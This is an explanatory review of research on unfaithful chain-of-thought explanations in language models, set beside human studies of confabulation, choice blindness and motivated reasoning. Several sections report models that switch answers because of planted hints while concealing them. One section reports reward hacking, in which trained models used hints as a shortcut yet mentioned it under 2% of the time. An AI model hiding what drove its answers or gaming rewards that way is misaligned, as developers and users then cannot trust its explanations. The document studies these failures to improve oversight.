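# Post-hoc rationalization and motivated reasoning in language-model explanations

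## What counts as rationalization, motivated reasoning and confabulation

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, but the reasons do not always match what produced the answer. Researchers call it rationalization when a model presents reasons as the source of an answer that came from something else, such as a suggestion in the prompt, the user's apparent opinion, or a role that the prompt tells the model to adopt.

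In a typical case, a model answers A to a multiple-choice question. A researcher then asks the same question in a fresh conversation, adding a line that says an expert indicates the answer is B. This time the model writes several sentences about the subject matter, all pointing to B, and then answers B without mentioning the expert. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested three small open-weight models with a nearly identical line about an expert, alongside other kinds of hint. In this literature, a hint is anything added to a prompt that points to a particular answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, give an example of how inventive the arguments can get. Once a hint was in the prompt, the model reinterpreted "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear of obstacles.

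A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm might write that it needs the third side, calculate 25 + 144 = 169, take the square root to get 13, and add the sides to get 30 cm. The model produces a chain *c* from the prompt *x*, and then an answer *y* from both *x* and *c*. The answer can therefore draw on the chain, the prompt directly, or both, and nothing in the set-up forces the model to use the chain.

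Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes outputs like the rewarded ones more likely. This works especially well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. But rewarding correct final answers does not directly penalize a chain of thought that misdescribes where the answer came from.

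People nonetheless rely on these chains. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers about chain of thought by how they used it. In 21.7% of them, a central method or safety argument depended on the chain reflecting the model's real computation. The figure is rough, since human labels for a sample of 100 papers came within one level of GPT-4o's, on a five-level scale, 80% of the time. Even so, this reliance is a reason to define the terms below carefully.

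### The terms

A *faithful* explanation correctly describes the factors that produced the answer, whether or not those factors are good reasons. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. An *incomplete* explanation gives some of the reasons that contributed to the answer and omits others.

Reasoning is *post hoc* when the model's answer precedes the chain of thought. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use the term this way in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* and call the early answer "pre-committed". In *rationalization*, the model also presents its reasons as the source of the answer when they were not.

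Motivated reasoning is selecting or weighing considerations so as to reach a conclusion set in advance. In people, this involves wanting something. When applied to a model, "motivated" describes a pattern in behaviour, without implying that the model feels desire.

Psychologists use *confabulation* for people who sincerely give a false account of why they did something, whereas Cox and colleagues use it for false factual claims in a model's reasoning. They sort chains of reasoning that end in a wrong answer into three kinds. In confabulation, at least one premise is false but the conclusion follows from the premises. In "non-entailment", the premises are all true but the conclusion does not follow. In "hallucination", at least one premise is false and the conclusion does not follow. In their example of confabulation, the researchers altered a model's activations, the numerical states inside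 it as it processes text, to push it towards answering "yes" when asked whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The model then supported its new answer with the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

A rationalization need not contain any confabulation. Every sentence the model wrote in favour of B might be true.

### Four test cases

In an illustration that Barez and colleagues use, a model asked for the square root of 144 can produce 12 from memory and also write that 12 × 12 is 144. Deleting the written step does not change the answer. The reasoning is post-hoc, but it is still a correct and easily checked proof that 12 is right. It is misleading only if someone reads it as an account of how the model got the answer.

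Cox and colleagues extend this point. Suppose a model can answer a question easily without a chain of thought, and someone plants a mistake in its chain of thought. The model can follow the mistake to a wrong answer, or ignore it and answer correctly. Most users would prefer the correct answer, even though the chain of thought is then unfaithful. So unfaithfulness is not always a fault in the model's behaviour, although it always limits what a reader can learn from the chain of thought.

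The expert's hint is a less innocent case. The model changes its answer from A to B, the chain doesn't mention the expert, and a reader comes away believing that the model picked B on the merits. Most researchers would call this rationalization. Zaman and Srivastava object to calling every such chain unfaithful. The hint may have changed which considerations the model wrote down, and those considerations may then have changed the answer, in which case the chain is incomplete but did contribute to the answer. They found some evidence for this by pairing a chain written under the hint with the original prompt, which had no hint. The probability of the hinted answer still rose. Leaving out the expert therefore doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect. In either case, though, a reader deciding whether to trust B doesn't learn the one fact that changed the answer.

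Suppose instead that the model writes, "I was leaning towards A, but an expert indicates B, so I will go with B." The hint again changed the answer, but this time the explanation is faithful. It may still be a poor reason, since nobody has said who the expert is. Mentioning the hint would not be enough, because a model can repeat a hint in order to reject it, or bring it up in a final check after reaching the answer another way. The acknowledgement rate, the measure researchers usually report, is meant to count only cases in which the hint changed the answer and the model credits the hint with influencing it.

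The hardest case is biased reasoning that actually produces the answer. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) describes a model that was trained with rewards for quick payoffs and then instructed to choose whatever brought the greatest long-term benefit. It chose the immediate payoff anyway and played down the larger, later one, saying "I may not even need it in a year". If this remark and others like it led to the choice, the chain of thought is an accurate record of bad reasoning.

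This is why Howe and Carroll treat motivated reasoning and faithfulness as separate questions. For them, a chain is faithful if it matches the process, and motivated if the process leans towards a conclusion set in advance. A chain can be both faithful and motivated, like the payoff example, or neither. Barez and colleagues recount an analysis by Jack Lindsey and others of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined something like a lookup table with a rough calculation of the sum. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as a schoolchild would. The description is wrong, but it isn't slanted towards a preferred result.

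Motivated reasoning is harder to separate from unfaithful reasoning than Howe and Carroll make it sound. If training fixed the model's conclusion beforehand, that bias is one of the causes of the answer, and a chain of thought that omits it is incomplete. A motivated chain would be fully faithful only if it stated the bias ("I want the quick payoff, so I will read the rule generously"). Howe and Carroll use a looser sense of faithfulness, in which the chain only has to match the reasoning as it happened. Their experiment does not show how often chains meet even this standard, because they graded the chains for biased reasoning and did not test whether the chains produced the answers.

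Researchers also use the word "motivated" in two senses. Mirtaheri and Belkin apply it by comparing a model's answers with and without a hint. They call a response to a hinted prompt "motivated" if the model chooses the hinted option only when given the hint, "resistant" if it keeps its original answer against the hint, and "aligned" if it chooses the hinted option both times. Howe and Carroll, who borrow their definition from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, mean that the reasoning works towards a desired outcome, for example by emphasising what supports it and downplaying what does not. The two classifications can easily differ, so the percentage of "motivated" responses under one definition is little guide to the percentage under the other. A model that openly defers to an expert's hint may switch to the hinted option without slanting its reasoning. A model may also reinterpret its instructions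 to suit its training when there is no hint, which a comparison of hinted and unhinted answers would not detect.

### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions:

- *Causal relevance.* Each step has to matter. If a researcher can replace a statement in the chain with its negation and still get the same answer, the statement is irrelevant.
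- *Causal dependence.* The answer has to come from the reasoning. Add the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle question, and a model may go through the usual steps, copy 32 at the end and never mention the line. The steps look like the basis of the answer and are not.
- *Completeness.* The chain has to contain every critical cause. It does not have to match the internal computation piece by piece; a simplified causal account will do.
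- *Soundness.* The steps have to meet the relevant standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or, in a legal case, the law.

Soundness differs from the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues write that it is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly and a faithful chain would then contain the error. A few lines later they call all four conditions jointly necessary, which contradicts this. They keep soundness for a practical reason, which is that people sometimes want models whose decision process is both readable and correct, so that it gives them useful signals. That is sensible to want, but it is a requirement on the reasoning rather than on the report of it. The model that defers to an unnamed expert and says so is reasoning badly but reporting faithfully. It seems better to treat soundness as a separate virtue. Barez and colleagues in effect do this at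 the end of their discussion, where they summarize a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate.

Completeness is disputed for another reason. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a model computes in many places at once, so any account in ordinary sentences must leave things out. Barez and colleagues accept this, so they ask only for critical causes. The disagreement is then about which causes are critical. On almost any reading, a factor seems critical if removing it changes the answer, such as an expert's hint that changes the model's answer from A to B.

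Different failures break different conditions, and some leave the chain more useful than others. This is how Barez and colleagues sort three common ones:

| Failure | Example | Conditions it breaks | What the chain is still good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalizing a hinted answer | The model copies 32 cm from the prompt and presents it as the result of its own steps | Relevance, dependence, completeness | Little: it actively misleads |
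| Silent error correction | The model writes the hypotenuse as 16, then adds 13 without comment | Relevance, completeness, soundness | The answer is right, but the written route may be wrong |
| Hidden shortcut | The model uses a lookup for 36 + 59 and leaves it out of its account | Completeness | Useful once someone has validated it |

The last row somewhat understates the problem with the addition example. If a model says it carried digits when it did something else, its explanation is false, not just incomplete.

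### Why reading the explanation cannot settle the matter

Suppose a model has seen the expert's hint and answers B. Without the hint, it might have answered A, or it might have answered B anyway. Its chain of thought can be word for word the same in both cases. The cases differ in how the model would have answered without the hint, which the chain of thought doesn't show.

Mirtaheri and Belkin show this with a real transcript. Qwen-3-8B, a small reasoning model, answered A to a science question but switched to B when a metadata tag in the prompt marked B as correct. A second model, GPT-5-nano, was given the whole transcript and a description of the hint, and judged that the hint had not driven the answer. Careful reading does catch some failures, such as a hypotenuse that changes from 16 to 13 between two lines. But a fluent rationalization will also be free of contradictions, so their absence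 doesn't show that the chain reflects how the model reached its answer. Asking the model how it reached the answer doesn't help much either, because the reply is another explanation that needs checking, as the account of carrying digits was.

Researchers have three ways around this. The easiest is to run the question with and without a hint, keep the cases in which the answer changed, and check whether the model's explanation acknowledges the hint's influence. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it tests only the influence that the researcher planted. Barez and colleagues add that a low acknowledgement rate is a sign of unfaithful chains, but a high rate does not guarantee that the other steps affected the answer or that the chain includes every other cause.

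Another approach is to delete a reasoning step, reword it or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't use the step, although models often have several routes to the same answer and may have used another one after the edit. If the answer changes, the step may have mattered, or the edited text may have been so unlike anything the model would write that it behaved erratically. Barez and colleagues regard telling these two explanations apart as an open problem.

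Finally, researchers can predict the model's answer from its activations before it gives the answer, or change the activations and see how the answer changes. This comes closest to examining the causes that a faithful explanation should describe. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and the more detailed methods scale badly to large models. Methods that need less compute can show that information about a hint is present inside the model without showing that the model used it.

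## How people explain and defend their judgments

Psychologists found the same problem in people long before anyone studied it in language models. Like language-model researchers, they usually expose some participants to an influence, check whether it changed their behavior, and then ask them for their reasons.

### Citing causes that had no effect

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments of this kind and added several new ones. In the best known, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

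In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". On average, the pairs doubled the rate of the target answers (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide." When the researchers asked directly, about a third said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these reports didn't match the actual effect. For each of the eight target words, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number actually influenced, and the results ranged from 0 to 244%.

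People also credited factors that had not affected them. Students read a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with a description of a baby's messy crib and some without it. Both groups reported the same emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly have caused such a response, as they might for a stranger, rather than consulting a memory of the mental process. In support, people who only read a description of an experiment made much the same mistakes about it as the participants had. Under this theory, people should still report their reasons correctly when the real cause is obvious.

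In an older experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of using a cord as a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third credited the swinging cord with giving them the idea. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help them. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

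The evidence against people's explanations is weaker than it first appears. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that their own guesses about what would matter were no better than the participants'. They also concede that a planted factor may have been only one of several causes. If the word pairs raised the rate of "Tide" from 10% to 20%, roughly half of the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may be a true reason for those students and an incomplete one for the rest.

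### Split-brain patients

A researcher can be much surer that a stated reason is invented when the patient's brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. Surgeons sometimes do this to treat severe epilepsy, by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. Gazzaniga (1998) explains that the right hemisphere processes the left side of the visual field and controls the left hand, and the left hemisphere does the reverse. The left hemisphere usually also controls speech, so a researcher can show the right hemisphere something that the speaking hemisphere does not receive.

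*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* recounts a well-known experiment in which a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw while his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. He then pointed to matching cards, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow, so the honest answer to "why the shovel?" was "I don't know." Instead he said it was simple: the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The same patient could read with his right hemisphere. According to *A little history goes a long way*, he stood up when that hemisphere saw the command "stand up", and explained that he had needed to stretch.

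Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does. These cases are excellent evidence that a fluent, untroubled explanation can come from a system with no access to the cause, but they are weaker evidence about everybody else. Discover's *The last of the split brain patients* puts the number of patients behind this research at about a dozen, all with a history of serious epilepsy. *Reason and less* also cautions against drawing a close parallel with ordinary people who overlook, say, a job candidate's good looks when explaining their preference. The differences may be greater than the similarities. An intact brain still has the route between cause and explanation, so something other than a severed connection must account for an explanation that leaves out the cause.

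### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues developed a way to detect when individual healthy people give reasons for something they had not done. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists had often cited but had not built a research programme on.

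In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

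Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of the 354 trials where the faces were switched, or 13%. Counting those who claimed afterwards to have noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often than those with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no overall difference. Some participants might have noticed but said nothing out of politeness, though Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews with the participants afterwards ruled this out.

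The reasons people gave for swapped choices were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons they gave for real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen the blonde woman, so they can't have produced the choice. Others described the face originally chosen, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many reasons were too general to assign to either face.

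The effect extends beyond photographs. Hall (2010) reports that participants in a later experiment with jam and tea detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Johansson and colleagues' experiment shows that people can give convincing reasons for a choice they didn't make, and that a listener couldn't easily tell these reasons from ordinary ones. They raise a "radical reading" of their results, on which confabulation is normal and truthful reporting is what needs explaining. The experiment can't establish this, because participants who received the photograph they had chosen might have remembered perfectly well what they liked about it. The similarity between the two sets of reasons makes it hard to judge a reason by how it sounds, but it doesn't show how often ordinary reasons are false.

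### Do people lack access to their reasons?

Critics have disputed the stronger claim, that people can't observe the causes of their own judgments at all. Adair and Spinner argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed the literature selectively, and that their participants may have been responding to what they thought was expected of them.

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), set out four criteria for a fair test of whether people are aware of what influenced their decision. Irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to look sensible, should not affect their answers. The questions should be about the information that drove the decision. The researcher should ask them during the decision or very soon after, and should provide the same cues that were present when the decision was made.

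Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking experiment fails the relevance requirement. People tend to look at things in a row from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the one before and switches to the new pair if it seems no worse. If all four pairs are identical, she will always end up with the right-most. She decides by comparing quality, and position matters only because it sets the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's. It would be odd to accuse her of being unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related point that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

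This objection defends the shoppers' honesty better than it defends their explanations. Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask whether the shoppers used the comparison rule, so nobody showed that they did. Even if they used it, saying that the right-hand stockings were better made wouldn't explain why shoppers chose them most often. The objection also doesn't apply to the clearest choice-blindness cases, in which people cited a hair colour that the face they had chosen didn't have. That hair colour can't have been the basis for their choice.

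The other main criticism is that if people were only guessing at their own reasons, an informed stranger should guess them equally well. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting statistical models to the choices.

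Reported and estimated weights matched well. The average correlation for an individual was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 is a perfect match. Around half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when these people were excluded (0.75 and 0.82). Observers who saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy were still worse at working out the weights than the person was, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% got the method entirely right, against about 17% by chance, and individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance.

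Morris and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people don't know how they make their choices, but it doesn't overturn the older experiments. Morris's participants knew in advance that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the questions listed the attributes that might have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had to come up with an influence that hardly anyone would suspect. People may well know how they weigh the considerations in front of them but miss a cause that doesn't look like a consideration. The critics' arguments don't rule out such causes either. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) accept Newell and Shanks's case against an intelligent unconscious mind, but warn against concluding that unconscious influences never affect decisions.

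### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

In motivated reasoning, the wish for a particular conclusion shapes the thinking that leads to it, whereas post-hoc rationalization explains a choice already made. In *The case for motivated reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the beliefs and strategies that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and use those most likely to produce it. A directional goal can bias how people search memory, build arguments, and decide how hard to check evidence.

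In an earlier experiment by Kunda, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, whom the article did not threaten.

Kunda also argues that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification for it, one they think would persuade a neutral observer. In experiments she discusses, researchers led people to believe that extraversion helps in life. Both introverts and extraverts then described themselves as more extraverted, but the introverts still rated themselves as less extraverted than the extraverts did, because their memories limited how far their self-ratings could shift.

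If people's motivated reasoning is limited by their ability to justify the conclusions they want, those who are better at building justifications should be able to get closer to those conclusions. But better reasoners should also be better at spotting weak arguments, including their own. Kunda's theory alone doesn't determine which effect is stronger.

### Myside bias and intelligence

Myside bias is the tendency to generate, test and evaluate evidence in a way that favours one's prior opinion. Unlike motivated reasoning, it doesn't require that the person wants the opinion to be true.

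*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviewed research on whether more intelligent people show less myside bias. It found that the size of the bias had very little relation to intelligence, which is surprising because people who score well on intelligence tests do better on many other reasoning tasks.

One of the experiments behind this conclusion asked American students whether a dangerous car should be banned. Some read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and about 78% of them thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only about 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, were no less biased towards the American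 car.

Stanovich and West (2007), in *Natural Myside Bias is Independent of Cognitive Ability*, extended the test beyond a single scenario by asking more than 1,400 students to evaluate factual claims that bore on their own lives, such as whether second-hand smoke is harmful. They measured bias as the difference between groups' evaluations, for example between those of smokers and non-smokers. Across eight comparisons, they found very little evidence that this difference was smaller among more able students. They did not tell the students to set their own positions aside, so the finding is better evidence of what people do unprompted than of what they could do if they tried.

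### The same numbers about skin cream and guns

Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017) argued in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that people who are good with numbers use that ability selectively, to defend what their political group believes. On this view, greater numeracy makes the bias worse.

They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy and then a small table of results. One version described a trial of a skin cream:

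| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Far more patients used the cream than went without it, so the correct comparison is between proportions. About 75% of the patients who used the cream got better (223 of 298), compared with about 84% of those who didn't (107 of 128), so patients who used the cream were more likely to get worse. Someone who looks only at the biggest number, 223, could wrongly conclude that the cream works.

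Another version used the same numbers, but the rows were cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns were cities where crime fell or rose. Read correctly, this table counts against the ban. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants in each version, so that for them the correct answer was that the cream worked or that the ban reduced crime. This gave four conditions with the same arithmetic.

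Most people got the skin-cream problem wrong, though the more numerate did better. With the gun tables, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. Highly numerate liberal Democrats were good at seeing when a ban had reduced crime but much worse at seeing when it had increased crime. The pattern was reversed for conservative Republicans. When the correct answer suited their politics, highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to find it, and less numerate partisans were about 25 points more likely.

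Kahan and colleagues propose that everyone starts with the tempting shortcut. If it gives a welcome answer, people stop there. If the answer is unwelcome, they look again, and numerate people are better able to find the calculation that supports their side. This would be a literal case of Kunda's limit, since people need to be able to do the calculation to justify the conclusion they want.

The finding has not held up well. Nurse and Grant (2020) reported a similar pattern with figures about climate change, but Ballarini and Sloman (2017) could not reproduce the original effect, and a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find reliable support for it. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a large random sample of Americans and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The original result depends on comparing the difference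 between partisans at high numeracy with the difference at low numeracy. Such comparisons need a lot of data, especially when most people get the answer wrong, so a first estimate can easily be too large.

Another problem is what the experiment measures. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out that people on opposite political sides usually hold different factual beliefs as well as different loyalties. Those beliefs can affect how people treat new evidence even if they have no wish to protect a group.

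To see how strong this can be, suppose that half of all studies are sound and always report the truth, while the other half are flawed and report either result equally often. A study now reports that a gun ban increased crime. A reader who was 90% sure that bans reduce crime should put the chance that the study is sound at about 17%, while a reader who was 90% sure of the opposite should put it at about 64%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same assumptions about studies, and neither needs a motive to reach their estimate. Kahan and colleagues asked people what the table showed, so a prior belief shouldn't change the correct answer, though it could give a reader reason to suspect a mistake and check the sum again.

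Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) tried to separate the two explanations in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. In three studies, they measured people's prior factual beliefs and controlled for them. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence, but this effect was no larger among more cognitively sophisticated people. The influence of prior beliefs did grow with sophistication, fairly consistently. These results remove most of the support for the idea that clever people are especially good at reasoning in favor of their political side, though motive may still play a part, since people may have acquired their prior beliefs through motivated reasoning.

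There is fairly strong evidence, from several kinds of task, that intelligence gives little protection against myside bias. The claim that higher intelligence makes the bias worse has much weaker support, and the larger and better controlled tests have mostly counted against it.

### Can rationalization be useful?

Fiery Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization is Rational* that making up reasons after the fact may serve a purpose. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms rather than from calculating costs and benefits. These sources can still contain useful information, because evolution, experience or culture has shaped them. When a person acts, invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and then adopts them, some of that information becomes available to deliberate reasoning. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction, since the person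 did not reason from those beliefs and desires before acting.

Suppose a family has always boiled a certain root for hours because that is how they were taught to cook it. Asked why, the daughter says that boiling must make it safe. Nobody in the family ever reasoned this way. But if the custom survived because the raw root is poisonous, her invented reason is true, and believing it will stop her from eating the root raw.

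Cushman's argument works only if the behaviour contained information worth extracting. Choice blindness is a difficult case for it, because the experimenter's secret swap gives participants no information about the faces. Yet Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) found in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* that participants who chose again later tended to favour the face they had wrongly received. Cushman could fairly reply that a mechanism can be useful overall and still produce errors when people are tricked. But his case then depends on how often everyday rationalizations contain good information, which nobody has measured.

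Several published replies to Cushman accept that rationalization has a use but dispute what it is. Jake Quilty-Dunn argues that it mainly protects people's image of themselves as competent and moral, which keeps them motivated without making their beliefs more accurate. Neil Levy suggests that it mainly benefits other people, who can cooperate with and learn from someone who gives reasons for their behaviour. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer instead read the evidence as showing that rationalization is rare and largely confined to choices between comparable options, where the answer matters little. That description fits choices between stockings or between faces well, but not opinions about gun control, where the dispute is over what shapes people's reasoning before they reach a conclusion.

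## Hints and user opinions planted in the prompt

Nisbett and Wilson could not tell which of their students answered "Tide" because of the word pairs, since a student who had memorized "ocean-moon" could not then answer as if they had never seen it. But a language model given a fresh prompt has no memory of the last one, so a researcher can ask it the same question with and without a suggestion and see which answers change.

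### The paired-prompt design

To measure the acknowledgement rate, the researcher takes the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option and counts how often it credits the hint in its chain of thought. Mirtaheri and Belkin call these responses *motivated*. The rate excludes *resistant* responses, in which the model didn't change its answer, and *aligned* ones, in which it would have given the same answer without the hint.

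How often a hint changes a model's answer depends on the type of question and the type of hint. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments, hints changed answers least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions. The most effective hint was a fake earlier reply in which the model had already given the hinted answer, followed by a request to explain it. An expert's suggestion changed fewer answers, and a metadata tag changed the fewest.

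Here is an invented example. A model answers 500 questions, each with four options, first without a hint and then with one:

| What the model does when it sees the hint | Questions |
|---|---|
| Keeps the hinted option, which it had already chosen (aligned) | 50 |
| Keeps a different option (resistant) | 300 |
| Switches to the hinted option (motivated) | 120 |
| Switches to an option that nobody suggested | 30 |

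If 48 of the 120 motivated chains credit the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 48/120, or 40%.

The last row shows why this figure may be too low. Models sometimes change their answers because of randomness in how they generate text, or because any change in a prompt's wording can tip a close decision. Here, 30 answers moved to options that nobody suggested, and each question had two such options, so about 15 answers moved to each. If accidental switches are spread evenly across the options, about 15 of the 120 switches to the hinted option were also accidental, and those chains had no influence from the hint to report. Excluding them gives a corrected rate of 48/105, or about 46%.

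The distortion is much larger when the hint is weak. Suppose only 30 answers had switched to the hinted option and 12 of their chains of thought gave the hint as a reason. The raw rate is still 40%, but around half of the switches would probably have happened without the hint, so the corrected rate is 12/15, or 80%. The correction is rough because some wrong options are more likely to be chosen than others. Asking each question several times without the hint would give a better estimate of how often the answer changes anyway.

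### The first results

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues applied this kind of test to chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks. Barez and colleagues attribute this drop to the reordered options, but Turpin's team also planted suggested answers, so it is safest to treat 36% as the largest drop that any of their biases produced.

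Those models had not received the training that reasoning models get. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39% of the time. Young notes in *Lie to Me* (2026) that the chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a long explanation is not evidence that the model has included everything.

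Chen and colleagues also studied how training affects whether models acknowledge using hints. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the acknowledgement rate modestly, and then the gains levelled off. They also studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut its designers did not intend, in this case using the hints. Training made the models rely on hints more, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is worrying because a developer reading the chains of thought would have almost no sign that the model had learned the shortcut.

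Most of these experiments use hints that point to wrong answers, which may affect how often models mention the hints. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model may comment on a hint because it conflicts with the model's own reasoning. If so, tests with misleading hints are weak evidence of how often models disclose help that leads them to the right answer.

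### Twelve open-weight models

Young's own study is much broader, covering 12 reasoning models from nine model families. All are open-weight, meaning their developers have released them for others to run. Young took 300 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, making 41,832 runs in total. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option, which Young picked at random.

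The hints moved answers to the target in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. Young then gave each of these chains to another model, Claude Sonnet 4, and asked whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the chain relied on it to reach the answer. The results for the five hints that added text to the prompt were:

| Hint | What the prompt says | Answers moved | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
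| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor of the subject believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag in the prompt lists this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

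The sixth hint moved the target option to position A without adding any text. It shifted only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the acknowledgement rates because the prompt contained no hint text to acknowledge.

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the influential hints. They did so least often when the hint applied social pressure, through an expert's opinion or their own supposed past answer, and most often when it involved cheating. Young suggests that deferring to others may conflict with the models' training to reason independently, and that safety training encourages them to flag cheating.

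The wording of the hints could be a simpler explanation. The unethical hint ends with an instruction to use the information. The consistency hint includes a reminder to reason independently, followed by an invitation to consider the model's earlier response. A model that follows these instructions will tend to cite the stolen answer key in the first case and write out fresh reasoning in the second. Because the hints differ in both the kind of pressure and the instructions, comparing them can't show which difference matters.

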